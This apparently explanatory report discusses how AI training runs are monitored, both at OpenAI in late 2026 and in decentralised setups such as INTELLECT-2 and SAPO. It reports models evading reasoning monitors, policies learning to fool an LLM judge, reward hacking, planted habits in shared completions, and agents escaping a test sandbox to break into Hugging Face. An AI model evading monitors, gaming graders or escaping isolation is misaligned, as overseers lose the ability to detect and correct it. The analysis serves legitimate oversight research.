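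Some defences against planted content have this structure, including the LLM judge that Blagoev and colleagues used on shared completions. In a run longer than their 100 iterations, honest policies might learn to write reasoning that passes the judge. Discarding flagged completions before calculating the advantages would weaken the incentive to do so, but the policy would still learn only from completions that the judge did not flag.

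OpenAI has since advised developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which the company published on 29 September 2026 as a step towards "safety cases" (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). Under the guidelines, developers should still penalise exploits, but through graders that judge what the model did. They should also clean the training tasks so that fewer exploits exist, and keep records of the model's activity that nobody can alter afterwards.

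The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a penalty on the answer could also change the reasoning.

### Monitoring at OpenAI in late 2026

Less reasoning can now be inspected than a year or two ago, at least in OpenAI's newest models. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that, according to Gizmodo, described monitoring reasoning as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the accompanying system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial"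 and reports it for most output lengths.

Models can evade monitors of this kind. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did so mainly when researchers had instructed it to, so the results are better evidence of its ability to evade monitors than of its tendency to do so. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

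A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, the monitor flags 1.6% of tasks. If it flags only 0.8% of a later model's tasks, that model may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving as often as before while the monitor catches only 40% of cases. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the number of flags alone cannot distinguish between the two. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

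Changes in model design could reduce monitorability further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which text passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard.

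Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors the model's internal activity as well as its text. Classifiers inspect this activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, the tools it used and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely security breach is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

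The company expanded this system after July 2026, when its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But the engineers knew about the incident when they built the system, so we should expect the system to catch it. A new case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

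In both cases, a model crossed a boundary it should not have, which leaves traces in network logs. A policy that wins reward with a persuasive wrong answer crosses no such boundary, so the response times are weak evidence of how quickly the system would notice ordinary reward hacking.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings and testing how well they could be monitored, both during training and before release. It relies on monitoring and isolation most heavily during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

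### Who can run the monitors

OpenAI controls its models, training data and machines, so it can apply all these methods to everything. In a decentralised run, what a participant can monitor depends on what it receives.

| Method | Trusted trainer | Shared completions | Federated preferences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden check | The trainer | Each node, on its own model | The server on its prompts, clients on theirs | Careful grading |
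| Style test | The trainer or validators | Each node, with its own evaluator | The server, with the pooled selector | Rewriting and a second round of scoring |
| Reading the reasoning | The trainer or validators | Each node, on the completions it sees | The server | Running a second model over the text |
| Inspecting internal activity | Validators, as they recompute | Each node, on its own model | The server | Training the classifiers |

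The trusted-trainer layout is the easiest to monitor, because the organisers hold the policy and receive every completion. Validators that run completions through the model for TOPLOC already compute its internal activity, so they could apply classifiers to it with little extra computation. INTELLECT-2 describes no such classifier among its checks.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring system uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. In INTELLECT-2, generation took 4.5 times as much computation as the weight updates. If the 20% figure applied there, monitoring every completion would increase the combined computation for generation and weight updates by about 16% (0.2 × 4.5/5.5).

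Staff time may be a tighter limit. Suppose 0.75% of the 4,096 completions in an INTELLECT-2 step, about 31, exploit the evaluator, and a monitor catches 80% of the exploits but wrongly flags 1% of the other completions. It would flag about 25 exploits and 41 legitimate completions at every step. Human reviewers could not keep up with that many, which is why OpenAI has automated investigators examine flags first.

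In a swarm with no central trainer, each node sees only a small part of what the others produce. If one completion in a thousand contains a planted habit, a node that reviews 100 completions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If fifty nodes each review a different 100 and share their findings, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will see it. But a dishonest node could raise false alarms to get a rival's completions thrown out. An alert would have to include the completion so that other nodes could repeat the test before acting.

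Internal activity is harder to share. A node that uses text from a different model cannot inspect that model's internal activity, and a volunteer's laptop may be too small to run the model even if its weights are public. The node can still read the text, but the judge that worked best for Blagoev and colleagues would also be hard to run on a laptop.

In federated training, the server can run the policy and read every completion, but it can't see the clients' private prompts or their reasons for preferring one reply to another. Clients could test the policy on their own prompts and report only a score, but the average score might hide harm to some of them. If 80 clients find the policy 5 points better and 20 find it 15 points worse, the average still rises by 1 point. To notice this, the server would have to see scores for separate groups, which reveals more about the clients. Any client can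 also report a false score.

Outside inspection also needs someone who can grant access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who can see model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. One question for Apollo Research is whether training gave the models a reason to work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier promise to give them the same access as employees. INTELLECT-2's organisers could grant similar access to their own run. In an open swarm, an assessor would have to ask each volunteer separately, and many may already have left.

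A lasting public record would make up for some of this. INTELLECT-2 already keeps a shared ledger of which node contributed what. If a swarm stored its completions in the same way, someone who noticed a strange behaviour months later could trace it to the nodes that first submitted completions showing it, even if those nodes had since gone offline. Nodes could then remove the affected completions and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

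Stopping the damage as it happens is harder. When OpenAI's monitor raises an alert, staff can pause the run, and in the trusted-trainer layout the trainer can stop updating the weights. In a swarm like SAPO's, each node's owner must decide whether to stop borrowing completions, and the policy will keep learning the exploit on any node whose owner ignores or misses the warning.
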